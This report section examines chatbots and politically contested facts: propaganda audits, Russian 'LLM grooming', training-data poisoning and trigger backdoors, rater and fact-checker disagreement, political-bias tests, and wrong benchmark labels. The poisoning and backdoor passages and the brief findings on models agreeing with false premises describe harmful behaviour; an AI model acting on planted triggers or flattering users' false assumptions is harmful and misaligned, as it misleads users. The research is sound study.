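| Audit | Source of the questions | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network | Answers repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims | Answers supporting the claim | 5% |
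| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda narratives | Answers agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |
| Demos | 50 claims from a sanctioned organisation | Answers endorsing the claims or treating them as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Answers repeating contested or false claims | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

The wording of a question also matters. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) investigated how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. The Insider reports that they did so in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for openly manipulative ones. An ordinary user's chance of receiving propaganda depends on what people ask, so none of these percentages measures it.

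Data voids do not fully explain why AI assistants cite sources that hostile states own or influence. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where the assistants should have had better sources to choose from.

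The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, although the assistants rarely identified them as such. The rate of hostile citations did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants select sources, not a coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, which is another reason not to assume that an assistant citing a hostile source has repeated a falsehood.

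### Telling training from retrieval

The distinction matters because an operator can quickly block a website from a chatbot's searches, but a claim the model learned in training remains in its parameters.

Researchers can check whether a claim came from a live search by asking the model the same question with web search turned off. If the model still makes the claim, that answer did not come from a live search. It may not have come from the campaign either, because a leading question can lead a model to agree with a claim that was not in its training data. A researcher could control for this by also asking about similar false claims that nobody has ever published. If the model agrees with those just as often, its answers are not evidence that the campaign influenced its training data.

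When a chatbot has search turned on, the researcher can remove the suspect pages from the results and ask the same question again. If the answer changes, the pages influenced it. This is better evidence than a citation, since a chatbot can cite a page that made no difference to its answer.

Dates can also help distinguish training from retrieval, because a model cannot have learned in training something published afterwards. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That is almost certainly too fast for training, despite the article's title, so the chatbots must have retrieved the page.

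*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for evidence of the training route. DFRLab gave the opening sentence of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training. The model continued a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

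This shows that the model was trained on state media text, but not that it would present the text's claims as true. Models also don't necessarily memorise pages that appear in a web crawl. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

The test could not settle the question for Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. Common Crawl held 37 of its English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says these will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its evidence does not support that much confidence. Developers filter and deduplicate crawls, and 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of two billion. On an obscure subject, however, even that few pages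 can be a large share of what the crawl contains.

### How much planted text does it take?

Controlled experiments show that a very small amount of text can affect a model. In the best-known result, from October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Roughly the same number worked for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more ordinary text. Producing gibberish is a different kind of effect from changing a model's answers to contested questions.

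DFRLab summarises this as showing that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of a model, which could suggest that they can also implant a belief. Hardly any other documents show the model what should follow a rare trigger, whereas a false claim about Ukraine has to compete with every accurate document on the subject. The experiment did not test how many documents it would take to implant such a claim.

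Further training on clean data may also weaken the effect, according to preliminary evidence that Mavroudis, one of the researchers, described to Fortune (2025). That would make retraining from scratch, which DFRLab calls the only remedy, less necessary. Mavroudis also warned that a model that had become slightly less helpful would be harder to detect than one that had stopped responding.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025, *Nature Medicine*) came closer to measuring false beliefs. Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but did as well as unaffected models on standard medical benchmarks. The study measured the increase in harmful output across a subject, not whether the models adopted any one false claim. The result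 suggests that a developer who relied on benchmark scores could miss the damage.

In both studies, the planted text was certain to reach the model, but text from a real campaign must first be collected by crawlers and pass filters. Spending on such campaigns is therefore not evidence that they work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website, posing as an American think tank, that published about 100 reports in nine days to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. The article does not measure whether any chatbot's answers changed.

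Poison Fountain, an activist group that became known in 2026, aims to sabotage AI by putting faulty material, including computer code with subtle errors, into training data. According to Red Hot Cyber, five people run it, some of whom work for major American AI companies, and its supporters cite Anthropic's research as proof that a few documents are enough. But that research tested attacks that use a trigger phrase, and there appears to be no published evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged any model. Training data also contains a great deal of working code to offset the faulty code, and developers can run code to check it.

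Heise's *Like peeing in the sea* makes a similar criticism of Nightshade, a tool that artists use to mislead image models. If only a few people use it, its effect on a large training set is doubtful. The trigger experiment shows that a small number of documents can do harm, but those documents all taught the model the same response. Unrelated errors from scattered volunteers wouldn't combine in that way.

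## What happens when the people who label facts are politically divided?

When raters divide along political lines, the majority label can depend on whom the developer recruits. Adding more raters from the same pool makes the label more consistent but doesn't remove that dependence. Raters' politics clearly affect their judgements of what is offensive or racist, but several studies found little or no effect on more factual labels. Professional fact-checkers rarely contradict one another directly, although they choose different claims to check and disagree more about half-truths. Developers and governments now have rules on political neutrality, but the usual tests measure whether a model treats both sides alike, not whether its answers are correct.

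### Why learning survives random errors

Random errors tend to cancel out, so a model can still learn the right label as long as it remains the most common one, as in the mushroom and battle examples. But the model needs more labels to learn from. If annotators swap two labels at random with probability *r*, the difference between the categories is multiplied by 1 − 2*r*. When the true split is even, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2*r*)² times as many labels to measure each category's share as precisely as before. That is 2.8 times as many if 20% are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are wrong, while at 50% the labels contain no information.

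### How recruitment decides the label

Political disagreement follows a pattern, so it doesn't cancel out when ratings are combined. Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B call a claim true. If group A makes up 70% of the raters, the share of "true" ratings is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. If group A makes up only 30%, the share is 41%, so the majority label changes even though the claim and the instructions are the same.

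| Share of raters from group A | "True" ratings | Chance that most of 5 raters say "true" | Chance that most of 101 raters say "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 30% | 41% | 33% | 3% |

Five raters from either pool will sometimes produce the other pool's label, but 101 raters will almost always produce their own pool's label. A developer who checked quality by repeating the exercise with another 101 raters from the same pool would find the labels very reliable, whichever pool it was.

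None of these numbers depends on whether the claim is true. An evenly split pool doesn't give a neutral result either. It labels the claim "true" because group A is more united than group B, and the label changes only when group A makes up less than about 43% of the raters.

### What politics does to real ratings

The clearest evidence comes from ratings of offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Conservative raters tended to find anti-Black posts less racist (correlation −0.44). Specific beliefs predicted these ratings better than political leaning did. The correlation was −0.57 for a scale of racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists, and 0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm.

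A second experiment was closer to ordinary labelling work, with 571 posts, 173 raters and six ratings per post. The associations were weaker. Raters' political leaning no longer had a clear effect on their ratings of anti-Black posts, but racist beliefs still did. Recruiting equal numbers of liberals and conservatives may therefore be only a rough way to balance the views that affect the labels.

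These differences can also appear in a finished product. Sap and colleagues tested PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, on anti-Black posts. Its toxicity scores matched ratings from people high on the racist beliefs scale better than ratings from people low on it.

Whether a post is racist is partly a matter of judgement, so these results may not apply to factual labels. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) compared subjective and factual labels, using social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination labelled by Democrats, Republicans and independents. The labellers' political affiliation affected how they classified a comment's subject, which the study treats as a subjective task, but had no clear effect on whether they thought the comment indicated vaccination or expressed regret.

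Even so, the annotators agreed less about vaccination (kappa 0.43) than about the subject (kappa 0.51). Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two raters each call 90% of claims false, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 91% agreement gives a kappa of just 0.5. The disagreement about vaccination probably had mostly non-political causes, such as vague comments, and a politically balanced pool of annotators wouldn't have removed it.

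*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) studied ratings of truthfulness directly. It found no evidence that crowd workers' own politics affected their errors (*p* = 0.23), or that they rated statements from parties close to their own more leniently. But their errors did depend on which party had made the statement, possibly even when they didn't know the party. These analyses were exploratory, and failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none.

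Small groups of ordinary people can also come close to matching professional fact-checkers' ratings. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from only the headline and first sentences, while three professional fact-checkers researched the articles in full. The average rating from a small, politically balanced crowd matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. That makes crowds a cheap substitute for fact-checkers, but matching fact-checkers is evidence of accuracy only if the fact-checkers are themselves reliable.

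### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Two fact-checkers who examine the same claim usually reach compatible conclusions. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared 11,639 articles from Snopes with 10,710 from PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations. They found 749 claims that both had checked, and the ratings were identical for 521 of them (70%). They then read the other 228 cases to find out why the ratings differed:

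| Reason for the difference | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Only Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" |
| Different focus | 59 | Did Congress raise its own pay by 21%? Snopes: "False". PolitiFact: "Mostly False", because office budgets rose |
| Claims not quite the same | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot, or only one died that day |
| Different dates | 13 | Snopes rated a claim "Unproven", and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later |
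| Contradiction | 1 | Did a remark about "anyone" who commits voter fraud refer only to immigrants? |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high. That is a fair judgement of the organisations, but a training program uses only the labels. Removing the 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim leaves 692. In 73 of these, about one in ten, the labels differed because of focus, timing or interpretation. A developer who merged the two archives would have to decide which label to keep in each case.

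Other comparisons show that fact-checkers disagree most in the middle of the scale. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements rated "Half True" or "Mostly False". The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave an overall kappa of 0.52.

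*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations' ratings of statements by President Trump. Agreement was moderate on how deceptive a statement was, but nearly complete on whether it was basically true or false. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* reports 95% to 100% agreement among three American fact-checkers on campaign advertisements from 2008 and 2012.

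Researchers often leave out statements that are hard to rate as clearly true or false. This makes the dataset's labels more reliable, but a good score on it is weak evidence of how a model handles half-truths.

### Which claims get a label at all

Fact-checkers differ more in what they check than in their verdicts. Only about one in 15 Snopes and PolitiFact articles covered a claim that the other outlet had also checked. The overlap can be much larger for a prominent speaker. The *Post* had checked 77% of the Trump statements that PolitiFact checked. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues, in which three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only one of the three had examined the influence of racism.

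Most fact-checkers focus on claims that look false. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 organisations rated only 8% of about 116,000 claims true. The posts that people ask chatbots to check appear to include a larger share of true claims. Grok, the assistant on the social network X, judged 51% of such posts true when it gave a true-or-false answer, though some of its verdicts may be wrong.

This difference can mislead a model trained on fact-checkers' archives. Suppose the evidence for a claim is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The claim then has a 30% chance of being true if 8% of all claims are true, but an 83% chance if half are. A model that learned the 8% rate from an archive would reject this claim even where half of claims are true and it should accept it. This would happen even if every label in the archive were correct.

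Politics can also affect which claims fact-checkers choose to check. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) compared six organisations in the United States and India. It found that about half of their articles had little overlap in topic with what the others published within 15 days, and that the three American organisations wrote about Trump in a strongly negative tone. A negative tone doesn't make a verdict wrong, and a politician who makes more false claims should receive more "false" ratings. But label counts alone don't show how much of a politician's record reflects their honesty and how much reflects the fact-checkers' choice of claims.

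### Can language models replace the raters?

Labelling with a language model removes the need to recruit people, but the model may have absorbed political associations from its training text. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used language models to repeat an Austrian experiment in which people judged whether statements about immigration, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", were positive, negative or neutral. Only the party named in the statements changed.

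The four models tested were 14 percentage points more likely to give a "positive" label when the left-wing Greens were named, and 16 points less likely when the far-right Freedom Party was named. The human coders had reacted only to these two parties, but the models also reacted to the two centrist ones. In the analysis that matches the one for the human coders, naming the Greens had an effect of 46 points on the models and 22 on people.

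Using the party's name is sometimes reasonable. "Modern and objective" is vague, and a reader who knows the speaker's party can better guess the policy behind it. Using the name is harder to defend when the label is supposed to depend only on the words, or when the question is whether a factual claim is true.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested whether details about the person posting a claim affect how models judge it. The study gave true and false claims from PolitiFact invented posters and changed only details such as the poster's job. A post-training method called Tülu-3 made models slightly more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook instead of accountant. Meta's post-training of the same base model did not have this effect. In one model, the researchers traced the change to the stage at which it learned from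 example conversations. Before that stage, a lower-status job had made the model slightly more likely to call a claim true.

The effect was smaller than one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models tested in October 2026 treated lower-status posters as less credible. All seven did treat a poster as less credible if two of the poster's earlier posts had been rated false. A person's record is reasonable evidence, but if fact-checkers examine one party's supporters more often, those supporters will collect more "false" ratings.

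Models are also poor at reproducing fact-checkers' finer distinctions. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims with six possible ratings. Without any documents, standard models scored only 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Some of the errors may come from the middle ratings, on which professionals also disagree. Scores rose as high as 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but those summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly needed to find the right summary and copy its rating.

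### One label or a distribution?

There are two main views of what to do when raters disagree. The first is that a good label exists, and disagreement is a sign that the instructions need work. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models answer questions about the news, follows this approach. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals set explicit editorial standards. Other specialists then judge whether an answer meets those standards, not whether they like it. When they disagree, a senior expert decides.

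Better instructions can increase agreement. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying sources, agreement rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a score similar to kappa. Their experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, after agreeing on a flowchart for deciding this, but only 0.39 on whether a factual claim was true. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim said that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

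*ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a dataset of claims about climate change, shows a similar limit. Annotators agreed well on labels about something observable, such as sea level, but less on whether a claim played down the impacts of warming or dismissed solutions. People who had not done the original labelling settled the 16.6% of claims that needed a final decision. In medicine, *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) gave five experts the same evidence on five claims. Agreement remained low after several rounds of revisions to the task, although 25 judgements are too few to show how common such disagreement is.

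The second view, perspectivism, treats disagreement as information. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) argues that a single label for a political image or text hides who disagreed and favours whichever group supplied the most raters. Sirotkina trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which groups will view an image more favourably, instead of giving the image one score.

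Sirotkina distinguishes two forms of perspectivism, following earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues. The weak form assumes that a correct answer exists and gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable, but still produces one label. The strong form assumes that several answers can be valid and keeps the whole distribution of raters' answers. The strong form needs only a small change to the training program. If 69% of raters say "true", the model learns to assign "true" a 69% probability, as it would match the shares of the Crimean documents.

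To compare the approaches, suppose only 41% of the raters accept that human emissions warm the climate, which is settled, while 69% accept that a higher minimum wage reduces employment, which researchers dispute.

| Method | Human emissions warm the climate | A higher minimum wage costs jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "False" | "True" |
| One label based on evidence | "True" | "Evidence divided", if the guidelines allow it |
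| Distribution of ratings | 41% "true" | 69% "true" |

A majority vote fails on both claims. The distribution of answers describes the raters accurately, but a model that treated it as the probability that a claim is true would be wrong about the climate. On the minimum wage, the 69% figure could happen to match the balance of research, but it would change if the developer recruited different raters.

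Evidence-based labels do better, but only if raters can also mark the evidence as divided. Wilde and colleagues allow only two labels, and tell raters to mark a claim "false" if the evidence clearly contradicts it and "true" otherwise, even if people legitimately disagree about it. Under that rule, "a higher minimum wage costs jobs" and "a higher minimum wage costs no jobs" could both be labeled "true". The rule works for catching clear errors in a model's answers, but its labels would be a poor guide to what the research shows.

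Perspectivists might accept a single label for the climate claim. Sirotkina recommends the strong form of perspectivism for evaluative tasks, such as judging tone, and says it does not deny that factual tasks have a ground truth. For factual claims, the best option seems to be a label based on evidence, with a separate record of how each group of raters answered. The model can then learn both what is known and who disagrees. Someone still has to decide which questions are factual and which of those are settled, and that decision can be political.

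### Knowing a political fact and acting on it

A model may have learned a correct label and still fail to use it when a user assumes the opposite. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this with positions that German parties had declared before the 2024 European election. These political facts have clear answers because the parties supplied the positions themselves. The researchers asked models directly whether a party supported a policy. They also asked loaded questions that took a false answer for granted, such as whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party supports.

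| Model | Direct questions, correct answer "yes" | Direct questions, correct answer "no" | Loaded questions, false assumption rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% |

GPT-4o and Mistral did much better when the right answer was "yes", which suggests a tendency to agree. A test made up only of true statements would therefore have overstated their knowledge. Ignorance explains only some of the failures on loaded questions. When GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions related to a loaded question correctly, it still rejected the false assumption in all three attempts only 53% of the time.

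GPT-4o was also quicker to reject false claims about the AfD than about other parties, even when it knew little about the AfD's position. Lachenmaier and colleagues say this could be political bias or an imitation of how people challenge controversial topics. The models date from 2024, and two of them are small, so current models may do better.

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested the opposite situation, in which a model is told to defend a statement that the evidence may contradict. It used 30 English and 30 German political statements, including ten in each language on which Dietrich considered the research divided. Each model received a fact-checking report and had to look for the legitimate point behind the statement.

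Claude Sonnet 4.6 always kept to this role on English statements that it rated as factually sound, about half the time on those it rated as opinion or impossible to verify, and never on those it rated as distorted. But Mistral Large defended 31% of the distorted statements. In English, Mistral kept to its role in 79% of runs on statements where research is divided, compared with 54% on economic and social policy claims that could be tested with data. In German, the rate was higher for the testable claims, so the study doesn't show that models are consistently more flexible when the evidence is divided.

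Refusing to defend a distorted claim is good behaviour only if the claim really is distorted. In this test, another AI model wrote the fact-checking reports, and the model under test judged the statement's quality itself. Changing the fact-checker lowered the rate at which Claude kept to its role on German statements from 48% to 33%. Mistral Large also judged whether each answer fitted the role, including its own, so the comparison between the two models is less certain.

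Dietrich's choice of statements shows how hard it is to label a question as contested. Dietrich classified research as divided on whether rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, but elsewhere describes the claim that it does as a view mainstream economics supports.

### The rules developers set for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to be fair on contested questions without treating every question as contested. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, calls for an objective point of view by default and a fair description of significant views, particularly those supported by reliable evidence. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 calls for balanced information where informed people disagree. But it rules out false balance, and where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally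 say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome.

Both companies have also published tests of political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI described about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from different political positions. A model graded the answers for five faults:

- presenting political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's slant
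- dismissing the user's view
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political answers could be biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A model counted as even-handed if it answered both with similar depth and quality. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the main grader. All these models are more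 than a year old.

Wilde and colleagues criticise tests of this kind for relying on artificial prompts, and OpenAI's in particular for taking its criteria partly from model outputs, which is circular. They also argue that companies are not well placed to judge their own products.

### An even-handed model can still be wrong

Even-handedness measures whether two answers are similar in quality, not whether either is true. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, and another asks for an essay arguing the opposite. A model that wrote two equally detailed and persuasive essays would get full marks, while one that instead explained the evidence to the first user might lose points. A model that made the same number of false claims for each side could also get full marks.

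*NewsBench* measures the two qualities separately. Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 political prompts to four models in May 2026, with web search available:

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim | Average share of claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 3.6% |

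GPT-5.5 had by far the fewest answers with a false claim but came third for neutrality, and Claude was almost the reverse. Among answers that failed the neutrality test and leaned clearly one way, most from Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini leaned left, and most from Grok leaned right. Length affects the third column of the table, because a longer answer has more chances to include an error. A smaller share of Grok's claims than Claude's were false, but Grok made more claims per answer.

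The accuracy ranking warrants some caution. The automated judge of factual claims used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, so it may have missed some of GPT-5.5's mistakes by making the same ones. It also tended to reject claims that the human experts had accepted. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that the judge was right or had a reasonable point in 60% of them. The neutrality judge was a Claude model, and Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their neutrality rules are debatable.

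### What governments require

An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models the US government buys. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, so its definition of neutrality is open to political dispute.

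The two requirements can also conflict. If one party's supporters reject a well-established finding, a truthful answer will look partisan to them. The order sets no test or passing score to settle such cases. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts. The order doesn't cover models sold only to the public, although a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may prefer to train it once.

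China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, give the state a much larger role in defining acceptable answers. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. They also require providers to take steps to make content accurate, write clear labelling rules, train labellers and check samples of their work. Labelling guidelines can therefore carry official positions into a model, and raters who follow them closely will agree with one another.

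A technical document from February 2024 set numerical thresholds for the Chinese requirements. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. Models also had to refuse at least 95% of sampled questions from a list they should not answer, and no more than 5% of those from a list they should answer. The second list included questions about China's political system and history, so a provider couldn't pass by making its model refuse every political question. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

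## What does a benchmark score mean when the answer key is wrong or disputed?

A benchmark score measures agreement with an answer key, so wrong labels lower the score of a model that is always right. Random mistakes usually lower every model's score without changing their ranking much, but a model that has memorised the mistakes can rank above a better one. Audits in 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark and serious faults in about 30% of the tasks in a major coding benchmark. Some disputed questions have no correct label, and researchers have begun to score models on these by how well they reflect the disagreement rather than by whether they are right.

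### How wrong labels change scores and rankings

Let *w* be the share of questions with a wrong label, *r* a model's accuracy on the other questions, and *m* the share of wrong labels that its answers match. Its score is

(1 − *w*) × *r* + *w* × *m*.

If 5% of the labels are wrong, three models might score as follows:

| Model | Accuracy on correctly labelled questions | Wrong labels matched | Score |
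|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Strong model | 97% | 0% | 92.2% |
| Memoriser | 95% | 100% | 95.3% |

The memoriser scores highest, although it gets about 10% of all the questions wrong. It could have learned the mistakes from the benchmark itself or from a source whose answers were copied into the benchmark.

The strong model's score rests on the assumption that labelling errors are independent of the model's own errors, so that a mislabelled question is as hard for it as any other. Real labelling errors probably cluster in hard or ambiguous questions, which models would have missed more often anyway, so the errors would lower their scores less.

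Rankings are fairly robust when few labels are wrong. The strong model scores two points higher than the memoriser on correctly labelled questions. If 5% of all labels are wrong, it stays ahead overall unless the memoriser matches at least 38 percentage points more of the wrong labels (2 × 0.95/0.05). If 30% are wrong, a difference of about five points is enough to erase the lead.

Wrong labels also give a misleading picture of what good models cannot do. The strong model loses 7.85 points, five of them on wrongly labelled questions, so nearly two-thirds of its apparent failures involve a fault in the answer key.

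Researchers have known about the problem for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites Northcutt and colleagues, who found label errors throughout widely used test sets in 2021. It also cites Gema and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, had enough errors to change the models' ranking.

### Spotting a wrong label from the pattern of answers

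Land and Bikel looked for wrong labels by comparing many models' answers. They used item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Stronger models match the label on a sound question more often than weaker ones do, but they match a wrong label less often because more of them find the real answer.

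In the version that Land and Bikel used, a model of ability *θ* matches the label with probability

*c* + (*d* − *c*) × *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty of the question is *b*, and *a* describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Very weak models match the label with probability *c*, and very strong ones with probability *d*.

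The researchers fitted this curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. They flagged the question if the curve with *d* = 0 fitted the answers better. For example, with *d* = 0, *c* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a model one standard deviation below average ability matches the label 44% of the time, and a model one standard deviation above average matches it only 6% of the time.

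They applied the method to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of several replies, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. After dropping uninformative questions, such as those every model answered the same way, they flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. When they set aside the subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong.

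The flagged group contains about 710 faulty or subjective questions. The unflagged group is so large that its 3% rate adds about 550 more. The method therefore caught only a little over half of all such questions.

These figures also rely on GPT-5.4, which classified the questions after reading other models' arguments for and against each label. People reviewed only some of the results. If strong models share a false belief, the method could flag a correct label as wrong and GPT-5.4 could confirm the mistake. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the data made almost no difference, but that doesn't rule out errors shared by many models.

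The method flagged six of the 165 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark. Land and Bikel assumed that the experts who wrote those six questions were right and that the stronger models had agreed on tempting wrong answers. An incorrect answer key would produce the same pattern, so they recommend using the flags as a list of questions for people to check.

### How mistakes enter benchmarks and spread

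Many errors were copied from older exams. JudgeBench, which tests models that grade other models' answers, takes the answers to its knowledge questions from the older MMLU-Pro exam. Land and Bikel's method flagged 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions. Correcting MMLU-Pro would not automatically correct the copies in JudgeBench.

Other errors came from mechanical rules. RM-Bench created worse replies by inserting factual errors into good ones. Its hardest chat section pairs a very short correct reply with a detailed flawed one, and the method flagged 32% of these pairs. Land and Bikel suggest that the short reply's lack of detail can outweigh the error in the detailed one. But someone who mainly cares about accuracy could defend the original label, in which case the strong models that preferred the detailed reply were wrong.

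In some pairs, neither reply was better. In one, both solutions to a geometry problem reached the correct angle of 37° and differed mainly in layout. In another, the user asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?" and both replies refused to help with violence. If a benchmark requires a winner for such a pair, the choice is arbitrary.

Translation can add errors to labels that were correct in the original language. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in Icelandic examine samples from 12 benchmarks. They found no valid examples among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. They found no severely flawed examples in their sample from WinoGrande, another reasoning test, which people had translated and adapted.

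In a reading test, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but it was translated into Icelandic as "kalkúnn", the bird. A model might still choose it as the closest option, so a bad translation doesn't always change the score. The reviewers put wrong answers and very poor translations in the same category, so their results don't show how many labels were wrong.

Benchmarks for structured outputs, in which a model extracts facts from a document into named fields, also contain wrong labels. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, report many errors in every public dataset they reviewed. One label gave the date of an examination as a person's date of birth, and another gave the end date of a lease as "five years". Goh and Mueller don't estimate an error rate, and their company, Cleanlab, sells tools for finding such errors.

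### Models that know the wrong answers

Wrong labels can help reveal contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Knowledge of the subject can explain why a model matches correct labels, but not why it matches many wrong ones.

Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the tests of preferred replies, compared with 38% for the other reward models. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were flagged, that difference would add two points to the model's score. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. They could also have chosen training data or model versions that did well on those benchmarks. Land and Bikel did not have the training data, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

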